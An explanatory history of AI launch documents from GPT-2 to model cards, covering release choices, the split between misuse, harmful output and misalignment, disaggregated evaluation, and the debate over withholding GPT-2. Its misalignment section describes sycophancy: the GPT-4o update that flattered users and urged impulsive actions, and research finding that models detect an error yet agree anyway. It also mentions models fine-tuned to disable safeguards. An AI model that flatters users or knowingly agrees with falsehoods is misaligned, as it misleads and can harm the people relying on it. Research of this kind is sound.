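# AI launch documents from GPT-2 to the DALL-E 2 system card, 2019–2022

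## What an AI launch document is, and the three kinds of risk it can describe

An AI launch document is anything that a developer publishes with a model's release to describe the model's properties and risks. Between 2019 and 2022 these documents included announcements on the developer's website, follow-up reports some months later, "broader impacts" sections near the end of research papers, model cards, and finally system cards. A model card, a format researchers proposed in October 2018, is a short standard document on one trained model. A system card covers a whole deployed system, including its filters and access rules as well as its model. The three kinds of risk these documents describe are misuse by people, harmful output, and misalignment. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know something about how a language model produces text and what a developer hands over when it "releases"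 one.

### How a text generator works

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

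$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The program writes by sampling. It draws one word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Developers often restrict the draw to the *k* most likely words, which keeps out most nonsense.

Because of the random draw, one prompt yields many different texts. A claim about what a model does is therefore a claim about how often it does it under a particular sampling rule, and a few samples chosen by the developer are weak evidence. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced the text generator GPT-2, OpenAI reported that about half of the samples were reasonable for topics common in the training data, such as Brexit. The company also noted that it had picked the printed samples by hand.

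The probabilities come from the model's parameters, of which GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Most parameters are weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between the simple processing units of a neural network (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). People in the field commonly call the whole set of parameters "the weights". During training, an algorithm runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more likely. OpenAI did this with 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Nobody writes grammar or facts into such a model by hand. The training objective doesn't reward truth as such, so a popular falsehood is a good prediction wherever web pages repeat it.

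Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, for example, and could then generate a review by specifying its star rating and product category. Since fine-tuning changes the weights, a document about the original model may not hold for the altered one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a fairly safe model, and counts thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

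### Paper, API or weights

A developer with a finished model can publish only a paper, offer access through an API (application programming interface), or release the weights. A paper describes the method and results, but readers cannot run the model, so they must rely on the developer's account of how it behaves unless they have the money and skill to train their own copy. With an API, they can test the model's behaviour themselves by sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, but the developer keeps the weights. If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can run the model on their own machines, study its internals and fine-tune it for their own purposes.

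*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, use inside a hosted application, use through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The step from API to download matters most for risk because the developer cannot undo it.

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has downloaded it can copy it. The developer can delete its own copy and hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove theirs, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but copies on private computers keep working. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, turned out to flatter users and encourage harmful behaviour, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had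 published and which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

The developer also has no central point from which to observe how people use a downloaded model, and can only look for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar models on its own API or altered versions on public sites. It can hide identifying marks in the model or its output, but these are harder to maintain once others hold the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still describes the monitoring of such models as underdeveloped.

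An API lets a developer detect and stop misuse, as in a case that OpenAI (2024) described to the US government. Together with Microsoft, the company detected and disrupted hackers working for several states who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. The company has an interest in this argument because it sells API access. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release, of which the first was revenue and the third was easier response to misuse.

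Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks, some of them for safety research. Outsiders can look for flaws far more thoroughly when they have the weights, and people with sensitive data can run the model without sending that data to anyone. A mistaken release is more serious because it can't be undone, but that doesn't show that releasing is a mistake. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), later called the company's nervousness about the weights of GPT-2 misplaced.

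### Misuse, harmful output and misalignment

Imagine a company that has trained a text generator on web pages and offers it to the public as a writing aid.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. For example, a man who wants to ruin a rival's restaurant might have a text generator write two hundred angry reviews, each in a different voice. The generator works as intended, and a more capable one would help him more. If the company has kept the model's weights private, it can watch for customers like him and close their accounts.

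Harmful output is biased, false, offensive or private content that a model produces without anyone intending harm. For example, a teacher might ask a model for a short biography of a town councillor and get one that includes a fraud conviction that never happened. The training data held almost nothing about the councillor, and the model filled the gap with the kind of sentence that biographies of politicians often contain.

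Misalignment is when a model does something other than what its developer or user wants, although it is able to do what they want. Suppose a user asks a language model how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Her message is hurried and full of spelling mistakes, and the model gives a wrong answer. When she asks again in tidy prose, it gives the right one. The model could have answered correctly the first time. It didn't, perhaps because careless questions on the web tend to get careless replies, and the model continues a text in the style in which it began.

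Misuse depends on a person's intention, harmful output on the content of the text, and misalignment on the gap between what a model can do and what it does. One event can therefore involve two of these risks. A developer can document harmful output by collecting examples, but to show misalignment it has to measure the model's ability and behaviour separately, because a failure caused by lack of ability is not misalignment.

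Other authors divide the risks slightly differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reserve "misalignment" for cases in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias that the model picked up in training. They call harm that the system did not foresee a mistake, so the invented conviction would probably count as one. They add a category for structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and they warn that their categories overlap and are incomplete. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had made a related point in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2. They argued that analysts had sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, but that some, such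 as the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence, fitted neither.

The harder cases to classify are those that could be harmful output, misalignment, or both. Suppose a user tells the generator that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a paragraph explaining why, and the generator writes one. The paragraph counts as harmful output because it is false, but it is less clear whether it is also misalignment.

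Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. Developers fine-tune these assistants on human judgements of which answer is better, and the judges sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an extreme instance. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended. OpenAI began rolling back the update after three days.

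There is some evidence that models of this sort have the correct answer available. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined twelve models with published weights. In each, a small set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) held a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement in isolation and when a user pressed it to agree. When Pandey silenced these heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, sycophantic answers rose from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently controlled whether the model deferred to the user rather than its factual knowledge. Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway, which would make the Great Wall paragraph a case of misalignment.

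Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, instead treat sycophancy as useful updating that gives the user's word too much weight. Models revise their answers in response to many sources besides the user, and more so when the information looks well supported. They also defer to the user even when no approval is at stake. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect that suppressing sycophancy would also suppress some useful updating.

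This changes the remedy more than the label. If the generator answers a neutral question about the Great Wall correctly but gets it wrong after the user's hint, it can do what the user wants but does something else, whatever the mechanism. If it is wrong both times, the paragraph is only harmful output. A user writing a comic novel may want exactly that paragraph, and then it is neither harmful nor a failure to do what the user wants. A developer can settle most of this by asking each question with and without the hint, but not by listing the model's false statements.

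### Publication before 2019

When researchers released a model, they put the paper online, often with source code, but few wrote about these risks. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) gives two motives for the field's strong norm of openness, which are to spread the benefits of research to all of society and to let scientists criticise and build on one another's work. Of the 100 machine-learning papers in a survey in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), 98 did not mention possible negative impacts, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. Good performance was among the values expressed in 87 of the papers.

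People worried about misuse were the first to argue for more caution. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and looked about five years ahead. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, civil-society groups and OpenAI. They defined malicious use loosely, as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They left out unintended harms such as algorithmic bias, which they thought had already received more attention. They examined threats to digital, physical and political security, including automated disinformation and online impersonation using synthetic text, images and audio. Much of their analysis relied on scenarios to forecast these threats, rather than on measurements of any particular model.

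Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons, a question the field had seldom considered. When researchers did withhold results, it was usually to protect intellectual property. In computer security, however, people who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker time to repair it before they publish. The report offered several ideas for study without endorsing any as the solution. One was a risk assessment before publication in especially sensitive areas. Another was "central access", under which customers use a capability through a provider without getting the technical details, much like the API that OpenAI opened two years later. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy had limits, since they expected well-resourced attackers to obtain code through espionage. They warned, too, that companies might cite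 misuse when their real motive was competition.

OpenAI included a similar expectation in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. It wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that it would share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. The Charter sets no criteria for withholding results and does not specify who would decide. Ten months later, OpenAI quoted the sentence about reduced publishing when it announced that it was withholding the full GPT-2. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the Malicious Use report.

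People disagreed about whether restraint was the responsible course. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) found both positions in a single code of ethics, the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of its principles is to restrict access to a system when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, while another is to keep AI research open and accessible to all.

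### Who reads a launch document

Brundage and colleagues had asked that anyone who restricts publication state the reasons publicly, so that others can judge them. Other laboratories are the most direct audience, because they may soon have a similar model and face the same choice. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results, and said it wanted to give the field time for discussion first. A laboratory deciding whether to restrict publication as well needs to know what someone who means harm could do with the model, and how hard it would be for others to build.

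OpenAI also urged governments to track the spread of AI and the growth of its abilities, so that governments and laboratories would have better evidence for decisions about publication and policy. A single launch document is of limited use for this unless other developers report the same measurements on their own models. Outside researchers read the documents to decide what to test next, and access to the model also matters a great deal to them.

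OpenAI's API attracted businesses that wanted to build products on someone else's model. Before an application could go live, OpenAI asked its developer who the end users would be and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. A business has to know how the model performs for those users to answer these questions and to decide whether the model suits the product. An average error rate can be misleading, because a model that does well overall may still fail often for one group of customers.

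## Model cards, October 2018 to January 2019

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem of misleading averages. It cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two standard collections of test photographs had lighter skin. A system could therefore fail often on darker faces and still score well.

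Timnit Gebru also co-wrote "Model Cards for Model Reporting" with Margaret Mitchell and seven others, most of them at Google. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. They wrote that organisations were already using trained models in hiring, medicine and policing, but that systematic errors came to light only after the people affected had complained. Any documentation that developers supplied contained very little about how well a model worked or what it was for. Other fields had learned to test separately for different groups. Crash testers, for example, introduced dummies with typically female features after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Mitchell and her colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every model they release, including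 test results for separate groups.

### Disaggregated and intersectional evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's error rates separately for each group of people or condition. Suppose a newspaper wants a classifier to block abusive comments, and tests it on 10,000 comments that its staff have already labelled. In 1,000 of these the writer mentions being gay. In each group, 5% of the comments are abusive. A confusion matrix sets the classifier's decisions against the right answers:

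| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Writer mentions being gay: abusive | 45 | 5 |
| Writer mentions being gay: harmless | 152 | 798 |
| All other comments: abusive | 405 | 45 |
| All other comments: harmless | 171 | 8,379 |

The classifier is right about 9,627 comments, an accuracy of 96.3%, and it catches 90% of the abuse in both groups. The trouble lies in the harmless comments. The false-positive rate is the share of these that the classifier wrongly blocks:

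$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{false positives}+\text{true negatives}}$$

Of the harmless comments whose writers mention being gay, 152 of 950 (16%) were removed, eight times the rate for everyone else (171 of 8,550, or 2%). The overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because comments from writers who mention being gay make up only a tenth of the test.

The same table yields three more error rates. The false-negative rate, the share of abusive comments that get through, is 10% in both groups. The false discovery rate, the share of blocked comments that are harmless, is 77% for writers who mention being gay and 30% for the rest. The false omission rate, the share of published comments that are abusive, is below 1% in both groups.

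Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all four and explaining which the developer tried hardest to keep low, because different people care about different rates. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about a low false-negative rate, and the people under surveillance about a low false-positive rate. The choice also affects whether a model counts as fair. A model with equal false-negative rates across groups meets a definition called equality of opportunity. Equality of odds requires equal false-positive rates as well. The newspaper's classifier has equality of opportunity but not equality of odds.

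Intersectional evaluation splits the results by two or more characteristics. Suppose women and men each wrote 475 of the 950 harmless comments that mention being gay, and the classifier blocked 114 of the women's and 38 of the men's. The 16% rate is then an average of 24% for women and 8% for men. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men.

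Splitting the results into groups leaves fewer cases in each. The 10% false-negative rate for writers who mention being gay comes from 5 errors in 50 comments, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The classifier may well miss more abuse in one group than in the other, but small counts make the rates uncertain, which is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals alongside the results.

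### The nine parts of a card

The proposed card has nine parts, in this order:

1. Model details: who developed the model and when, which version it is and how it differs from earlier ones, what type of model it is, its licence, and where to send questions. Companies may keep proprietary training techniques to themselves.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. The model for this part was the warning label on food and toys.
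3. Factors: whatever might change the model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting. The developer lists the factors it expects to matter and the factors it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them, any decision threshold (the score above which the model's answer counts as "yes"), and the method of estimating uncertainty.
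5. Evaluation data: the datasets used for testing, why the developer chose them, and how it prepared them. They should include difficult cases as well as typical ones.
6. Training data: the same details where possible. If the data are confidential, the developer should at least describe how they are distributed over groups.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results for each factor, then for combinations of factors.
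8. Ethical considerations: any sensitive data, any bearing on matters such as health or safety, the steps taken to reduce risks, and especially fraught uses. The developer also tries to identify who might suffer harm, how likely it is and how serious. If it can't tell, it notes that it considered the question.
9. Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data or further tests that someone should run.

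Mitchell and colleagues expected a developer to have already concluded, after careful review, that a model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks. They did not intend the card to settle whether to release the model. They acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They therefore wanted other checks too, including third-party audits and "adversarial testing", in which people try to make a system fail.

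### The smiling detector and the toxicity classifier

One of the paper's two sample cards documents a classifier that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained and tested it on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They intended it for uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures or describing images to blind people, and particularly for younger users. They warned against using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged facial appearance rather than emotion.

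At a decision threshold of 0.5, all four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. The false discovery rate, the share of people classified as smiling who were not, was much higher for older men than for other age and gender groups. Men as a whole had a higher false-negative rate, meaning the model missed more of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training on pictures of older men.

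CelebA doesn't label skin type, so the card has no results for it, although Buolamwini's work had shown that it matters. Mitchell and colleagues state this gap under caveats, so a reader knows the test hasn't been run.

The other card documents TOXICITY, a classifier offered through Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, developed the classifier in 2017. It estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic, which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw meant it to help human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments, and advised against fully automatic moderation. The training data were confidential, but included comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

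For the test, Mitchell and colleagues created artificial comments by putting different identity terms into the same template sentences. Real comments about some groups are disproportionately toxic, which makes it hard to tell whether a classifier is reacting to the abuse or to the group's name. With templates, every group gets both toxic and harmless sentences. The templates cover only a small set of very specific comments, a drawback the card states.

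The measure is pinned AUC. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pinned AUC calculates this probability for each identity term against a background of comments about other groups.

Version 1 of TOXICITY did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". The Perspective team used techniques to reduce bias in version 5, which performed more evenly across the terms. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers might find such biases earlier if they routinely wrote cards when launching an API. The example is weak evidence for this, since some users had already noticed the problem in version 1 and the card came after the fix. A developer who never thought to test the word "gay" would have produced a card that didn't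 show the bias.

Other researchers proposed related documents in the same year. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a record of its motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a similar practice for language data. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed that suppliers of AI services declare each service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, as suppliers in other industries declare that a product conforms to a standard.

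### A card for a text generator

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the framework could apply to any trained model. But both of their sample cards cover models with a known task, known groups and a right answer for every input. A text generator that continues whatever prompt a user types starts with none of these. OpenAI soon wrote cards for two such models, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The model details section of a model card applies easily to a language model. The training data section also applies in principle, but a developer who has collected text from millions of web pages can hardly report which groups of people wrote it or appear in it.

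Intended use is still worth stating, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses. The smiling detector's card rules out emotion detection, which protects users from an obvious mistake. If a general-purpose model's card ruled out fake restaurant reviews, it would inform honest customers but wouldn't stop someone who intended to write them.

Factors become more complicated because they now include both the people who write the prompts and the people the output describes. A developer can study the writers by comparing prompts in different languages or dialects. It can study the people described by using the template method from the toxicity card, putting different identity terms into the same prompt and comparing the continuations. Such a prompt is a bias probe, written to show what a model tends to say about a group or topic.

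The metrics and quantitative analyses are the hardest parts to apply to open-ended text generation. A confusion matrix requires a correct answer, and a prompt such as "My new neighbour is" has no correct continuation. For translation and speech recognition systems, which also produce text, Mitchell and colleagues suggested comparing the usual scores across groups. But those scores measure how close the output comes to a reference text, which an open-ended prompt doesn't have.

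A developer can get around this by testing the generator on a narrow task with right answers, such as factual questions, but such a task covers only a fraction of what users do. The developer can instead sample many continuations of each prompt and have people or a classifier judge them. It then has to report the sampling rule, which affects the results much as a decision threshold affects a classifier's results. A classifier used as a judge also adds its own errors. If a developer had used version 1 of TOXICITY to measure a generator's output, harmless sentences about gay people might have counted as toxic.

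The ethical considerations section suits a text generator well because it prompts the developer to think about both misuse and harmful output. But the developer can complete it in prose without testing anything, so a card for a generator is likely to contain more discussion and less measurement than the two sample cards.

None of the nine parts contains a question about misalignment. The prompts cover how often a model makes errors and for whom, but not whether the model was capable of doing better. This distinction hardly arises for a smiling detector, because its developer trained it on the task that users want done. It matters more for a text generator, which is trained to predict web pages when its users want something else.

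The factors section of a model card comes closest to covering misalignment. A developer who treated spelling mistakes as a factor, and reported accuracy with and without them, would have documented the misalignment in the cooked rice example. Disaggregated evaluation can therefore find it if the results are split by type of prompt instead of by group of people. But Mitchell and colleagues ask for factors that a developer can foresee, such as groups, cameras and lighting, so a developer would have to suspect the misalignment already to test for it.

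Later schemes have separate items for such behaviour. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models and included items for both deception and sycophancy. The largest gap was in deception, where the documentation lost 148 of a possible 200 points. It lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and 116 of 200 on child safety. Three language models did the scoring from search results, so some of the missing information may exist where the search did not find it.

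### How developers fill in their cards

Developers often leave most of a card empty even when the format fits their model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most downloaded sentiment analysis models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The format fits these models because they have a known task, classifying text as positive, negative or neutral, with right answers to test against. Four annotators compared each card with the 39 items in Hugging Face's template and settled disagreements by majority vote. They found no information on bias, risks and limitations for 96% of the models, on out-of-scope use for 99%, or on training data for about 68%.

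Kadasi and colleagues also ran the models themselves. About 88% of the models whose cards reported a comparable performance score did worse in the new tests than reported. But almost none of the developers had specified their evaluation data, so the new tests often used different texts, and classifiers commonly do worse on unfamiliar material. Kadasi and colleagues' conclusion that the developers overstated performance is therefore too strong.

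The study also makes model cards look worse than the ones most users would see. The sample came from 1,207 models, of which the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads, and the more popular models tended to have fuller cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, had found the same tendency in 32,111 cards of all kinds from October 2022. Only 17.4% of those cards had a section on limitations, compared with 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models. Developers who reported test results tended to give one score for the whole test set and usually left out the breakdown by group, which was the main point of the 2018 proposal.

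There is little sign of improvement since then. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to extract information on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. These figures are probably too low, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas Kadasi and colleagues found at least some information on direct use for about 15% of theirs.

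Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a card for 498 of them and safety-related content for 376. Much of this content was general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without a test method or any observed failures.

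Writing a model card takes little time. For an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Testing a model separately on each group is harder because it requires datasets labeled by group, which Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2018 were uncommon.

According to Chae and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now require developers to disclose safety risks. These duties apply mainly to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations under the EU law or $10^{26}$ under California's.

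## GPT-2 announced and withheld, February to May 2019

On 14 February 2019, a few weeks after Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards in Atlanta, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a post on its website and a technical paper. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI was the first major research organisation known to keep AI work secret for safety reasons. Vincent (2019) pointed out in *The Verge* that a smaller group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made secrecy its default three months earlier.

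### The announcement of 14 February

GPT-2 was the largest of four language models that OpenAI had trained on the same text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The text came from 8 million web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI used only links that had earned at least three points from users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading.

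OpenAI published the technical paper, some code for generating text, and the smallest of the four models, with 117 million parameters. It held back the weights of the full GPT-2, the training data and the training code. The announcement listed four malicious uses that the company could imagine:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating the production of abusive or faked posts on social media
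- automating the production of spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money

MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) appeared the same day and opened with an example of the first use. In the example, Russia declares war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fires a missile.

All four items are forms of misuse. OpenAI also mentioned "biased" language among its reasons for withholding the model, but gave no example or measurement of bias. It did report that GPT-2 sometimes failed by repeating itself, changing the subject abruptly, or writing about impossible events such as fires burning under water. A user usually needed a few tries to get a good sample, and more on technical or obscure subjects.

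The announcement's only figure for the quality of GPT-2's open-ended text was the estimate that about half the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI did not explain who had judged the samples or how many there were. If the estimate was right, someone who wanted a thousand usable fake articles would have to generate about two thousand and read them all to find them.

### The technical paper

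*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) does not discuss misuse, bias or any other harm to society, or explain why OpenAI withheld the full model. The only limits it reports are in performance. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries of news articles scored only slightly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The paper calls GPT-2's performance on tasks without special training "far from use-able" in practice.

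A few of the results still bear on risk. Given the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in the training data, GPT-2 recited the speech when the program always took the most likely next word. A model that can do this might also reproduce private information, such as someone's home address. Radford and colleagues compared GPT-2's continuations of unseen articles with the real continuations, and found that the model's text shared fewer eight-token sequences with the training data than the real text did. They wanted to know whether memorised text had inflated the test scores, and they did not look for private information.

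Radford and colleagues also found that GPT-2 could do more than it did by default. It summarised articles better when they added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") at the end, and without this hint its average score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. In another test, the model supplied the last word of a passage correctly 52.7% of the time, and most of its mistakes were plausible next words that could not end the sentence. A simple filter against such words raised the score to 63.2%. This kind of gap between ability and behaviour defines misalignment, though here it was harmless. They treated it as a problem of how to pose the task.

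### The argument for withholding

OpenAI did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the decision rests on three premises:

1. GPT-2 makes deceptive text much cheaper to produce.
2. A delay gives other people time to prepare for this.
3. Few groups can copy the model soon, so withholding it produces a delay.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment, without claiming to be sure it was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In a live discussion reported by VentureBeat, OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were being cautious because they weren't highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which researchers published unless somebody had a strong reason not to. Brundage also told Vincent that releasing the full model would be irreversible, so OpenAI could justify a short delay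 with weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need.

### Did GPT-2 make deception cheaper?

Delip Rao, an expert on text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, doubted that writing was the obstacle for people trying to deceive others. He told Vincent that people who make fake news mostly copy and paste pieces of other stories. He added that spam filters look at signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity, as well as the text. He thought OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, likewise objected that the company had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment.

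Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, examined the samples in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). In the best known, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 named the animals after their "distinctive horn" and then described them as having four horns. Zhang thought that an absurd prompt made such nonsense harder to notice, and that nobody could directly misuse any of the samples OpenAI had shown. He had also looked at the wrong page of unselected samples. After Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, told him so, Zhang added a correction conceding that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones than he had thought.

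Eric Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake news has never needed to be consistent. He worried more about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. The fake comments against net neutrality that flooded the US Federal Communications Commission were recognizable because they followed nearly identical formats, but GPT-2 could write any number of short comments that all differed.

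Rao and Zelikman were describing different tasks. One false article can reach a million readers, so its author gains little from generating text quickly, but faking public opinion takes thousands of distinct texts. Each text need only be a sentence or two long, which leaves little room for errors like the four-horned unicorns in GPT-2's sample story. The premise that GPT-2 would save time or money is therefore more convincing for social media posts than for news articles, although fake news got most of the attention. In February 2019 neither side had measured those savings.

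Brundage responded to the charge of exaggeration by saying that OpenAI had meant to warn about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2, and should have distinguished the two more precisely. But if the main danger lay in later models, it was less clear why OpenAI needed to withhold this one. Zelikman's reason for withholding it was that the field should work out its rules on a low-stakes case before it faced a high-stakes one. Ryan Lowe of McGill University, in a response quoted in Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, also urged researchers to start talking openly about standards for ethical release. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, later credited OpenAI with opening a public debate by describing the model's abilities, what it was withholding and why.

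### Would a delay help people prepare?

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security term for warning a software maker of a flaw before publishing it. An attack that comes without such warning is called a zero-day attack. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, found the comparison partly persuasive in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had warned about their misuse, but people didn't take the warnings seriously until they saw GPT-2's output. He was reluctant to promote a norm that zero-day threats are acceptable in AI.

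EFF rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure because no manufacturer can repair the public's readiness to believe a convincing article, and because responsible disclosure ends in publication, whereas OpenAI had set no date. Zhang too would have accepted a short delay if the company had committed to a release date. But the lack of a manufacturer who can repair the problem also weakens the case for openness. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because somebody can then fix it for every user. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which started from the GPT-2 debate, concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security.

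Zhang believed that the public could defend itself against the technology once people knew about it. He argued that awareness protects people from deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, but not from destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons. People who know about Photoshop don't believe a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, and he expected readers to become similarly sceptical of text.

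Zelikman doubted that awareness would be enough. People use pictures online mostly to support what they say in words, so distrust of words would harm them more. A reader who knows that machines write many of the comments on a forum still can't tell which ones. Websites could verify every user's identity, but that would end anonymity. If people trusted only those they already knew, they would hear fewer opposing views.

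Howard thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools to identify and answer disinformation, and that this would work better if many people had them. He didn't know whether it was worse to release GPT-2, which would bring malicious use sooner, or to withhold it, which would leave fewer defences. OpenAI responded to the complaint about access by saying it might invite more people to test the model.

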